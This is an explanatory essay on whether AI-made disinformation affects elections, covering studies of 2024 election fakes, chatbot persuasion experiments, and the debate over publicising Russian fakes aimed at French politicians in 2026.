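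Disinformation could reach a national audience in France well before generative AI. Ahead of the 2017 presidential election, Moscow-linked outlets claimed that Macron had a secret bank account in the Bahamas, and Marine Le Pen raised the claim in the debate before the run-off, as Laborde recalls. Macron won with about two thirds of the vote. Nobody knows how many votes he lost to the rumour, because the same election cannot be observed without it, and researchers have the same difficulty measuring the effect of AI-made fakes.

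Studies of the 2024 elections mostly counted fakes. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, Stockwell (2024), of the Alan Turing Institute in London, counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Those 27 cases are few for three large campaigns. But the method misses fakes that circulated privately or that nobody recognised as AI-made, and a single well-timed fake could matter more than twenty others. Stockwell also saw harm that would not show up in election results, such as confusion about which content was genuine.

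Kapoor and Narayanan expected small effects because, in their view, demand limits political misinformation more than supply does. They argued that people accept and share claims that fit what they already believe, and that such claims were plentiful before AI. If so, more false articles will mostly compete for the same readers.

*A.I. Is Starting to Wear Down Democracy* (Myers and Thompson, 2025), a New York Times article, described Romania's presidential election as the first major one in which AI played a decisive role. It also reported that the International Panel on the Information Environment, a research organisation, found that generative AI was used in more than 80% of the 2024 elections it examined.

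Neither claim shows an effect on voters. In Romania, judges changed the outcome by annulling the vote. Nobody showed how many votes the TikTok campaign had changed, let alone how many had changed because of AI. The 80% figure measures how common AI use was, including candidates' use of it for ordinary tasks such as translation.

Experiments with chatbots provide firmer evidence that AI can change political preferences. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had participants talk to a chatbot that was instructed to argue for one candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a conversation with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

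The participants had agreed to the conversation and paid attention to it, unlike most people who come across a video in their feed. The chatbots also relied on argument, without forged scandals or false identities. The results therefore provide little evidence about Storm-1516's current methods. They are more relevant to how disinformation could develop, since millions of people in France now consult a chatbot every day, according to Badouard (2026) in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*.

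### The dispute over publicity

The fakes about Édouard Philippe, Gabriel Attal and Raphaël Glucksmann in summer 2026 received a great deal of press coverage, but RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) reported on 10 August that very few internet users had seen them directly. In September, Laborde also called their reach "relatively limited". The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026) reported that the operators had used AI voices and forged documents. Even so, they had not found much of an audience by themselves. Most people who know about these fakes probably heard of them from the news.

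Some critics therefore think publicising such attacks is counterproductive, as RTL's *Les ingérences russes s'invitent dans la campagne de 2027* (2026) reported five days later. A warning about a rumour usually has to repeat it. Someone who would never have seen the claim that Attal has Parkinson's disease may hear it on the evening news and later remember the illness better than the denial. Matryoshka's operators even ask newsrooms to verify their fakes, which suggests that they want the attention. Journalists at a discussion reported by GIJN, an international network for investigative journalism, also warned that reacting to the wrong fakes risks amplifying them.

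There is a good case for publicity too. Leloup thought exposure might deter the culprits, and journalists can name them without repeating every rumour. Publicity also gives people who have been impersonated a chance to respond, as Edwy Plenel did when he disowned the imitation of his voice. Voters are better prepared for a story if they first hear of it as a Russian fabrication than if they first see it on what looks like a real newspaper's site. A published correction also gives chatbots something to find other than the Pravda network's version.

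Given the small direct audience, critics can say that the press spread the fakes, while defenders can reply that early warnings stopped them from going further. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to compare these fakes with similar ones that nobody publicised.

*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook et al., 2020) advises against drawing attention to falsehoods that few people have heard, but finds little reason to fear that corrections generally strengthen belief in the original claim. By that standard, the details of the rumours about Attal and the others probably deserved less coverage than they got. The suspected involvement of a foreign state in a presidential campaign was still news, and journalists could have reported it without repeating every invented illness.
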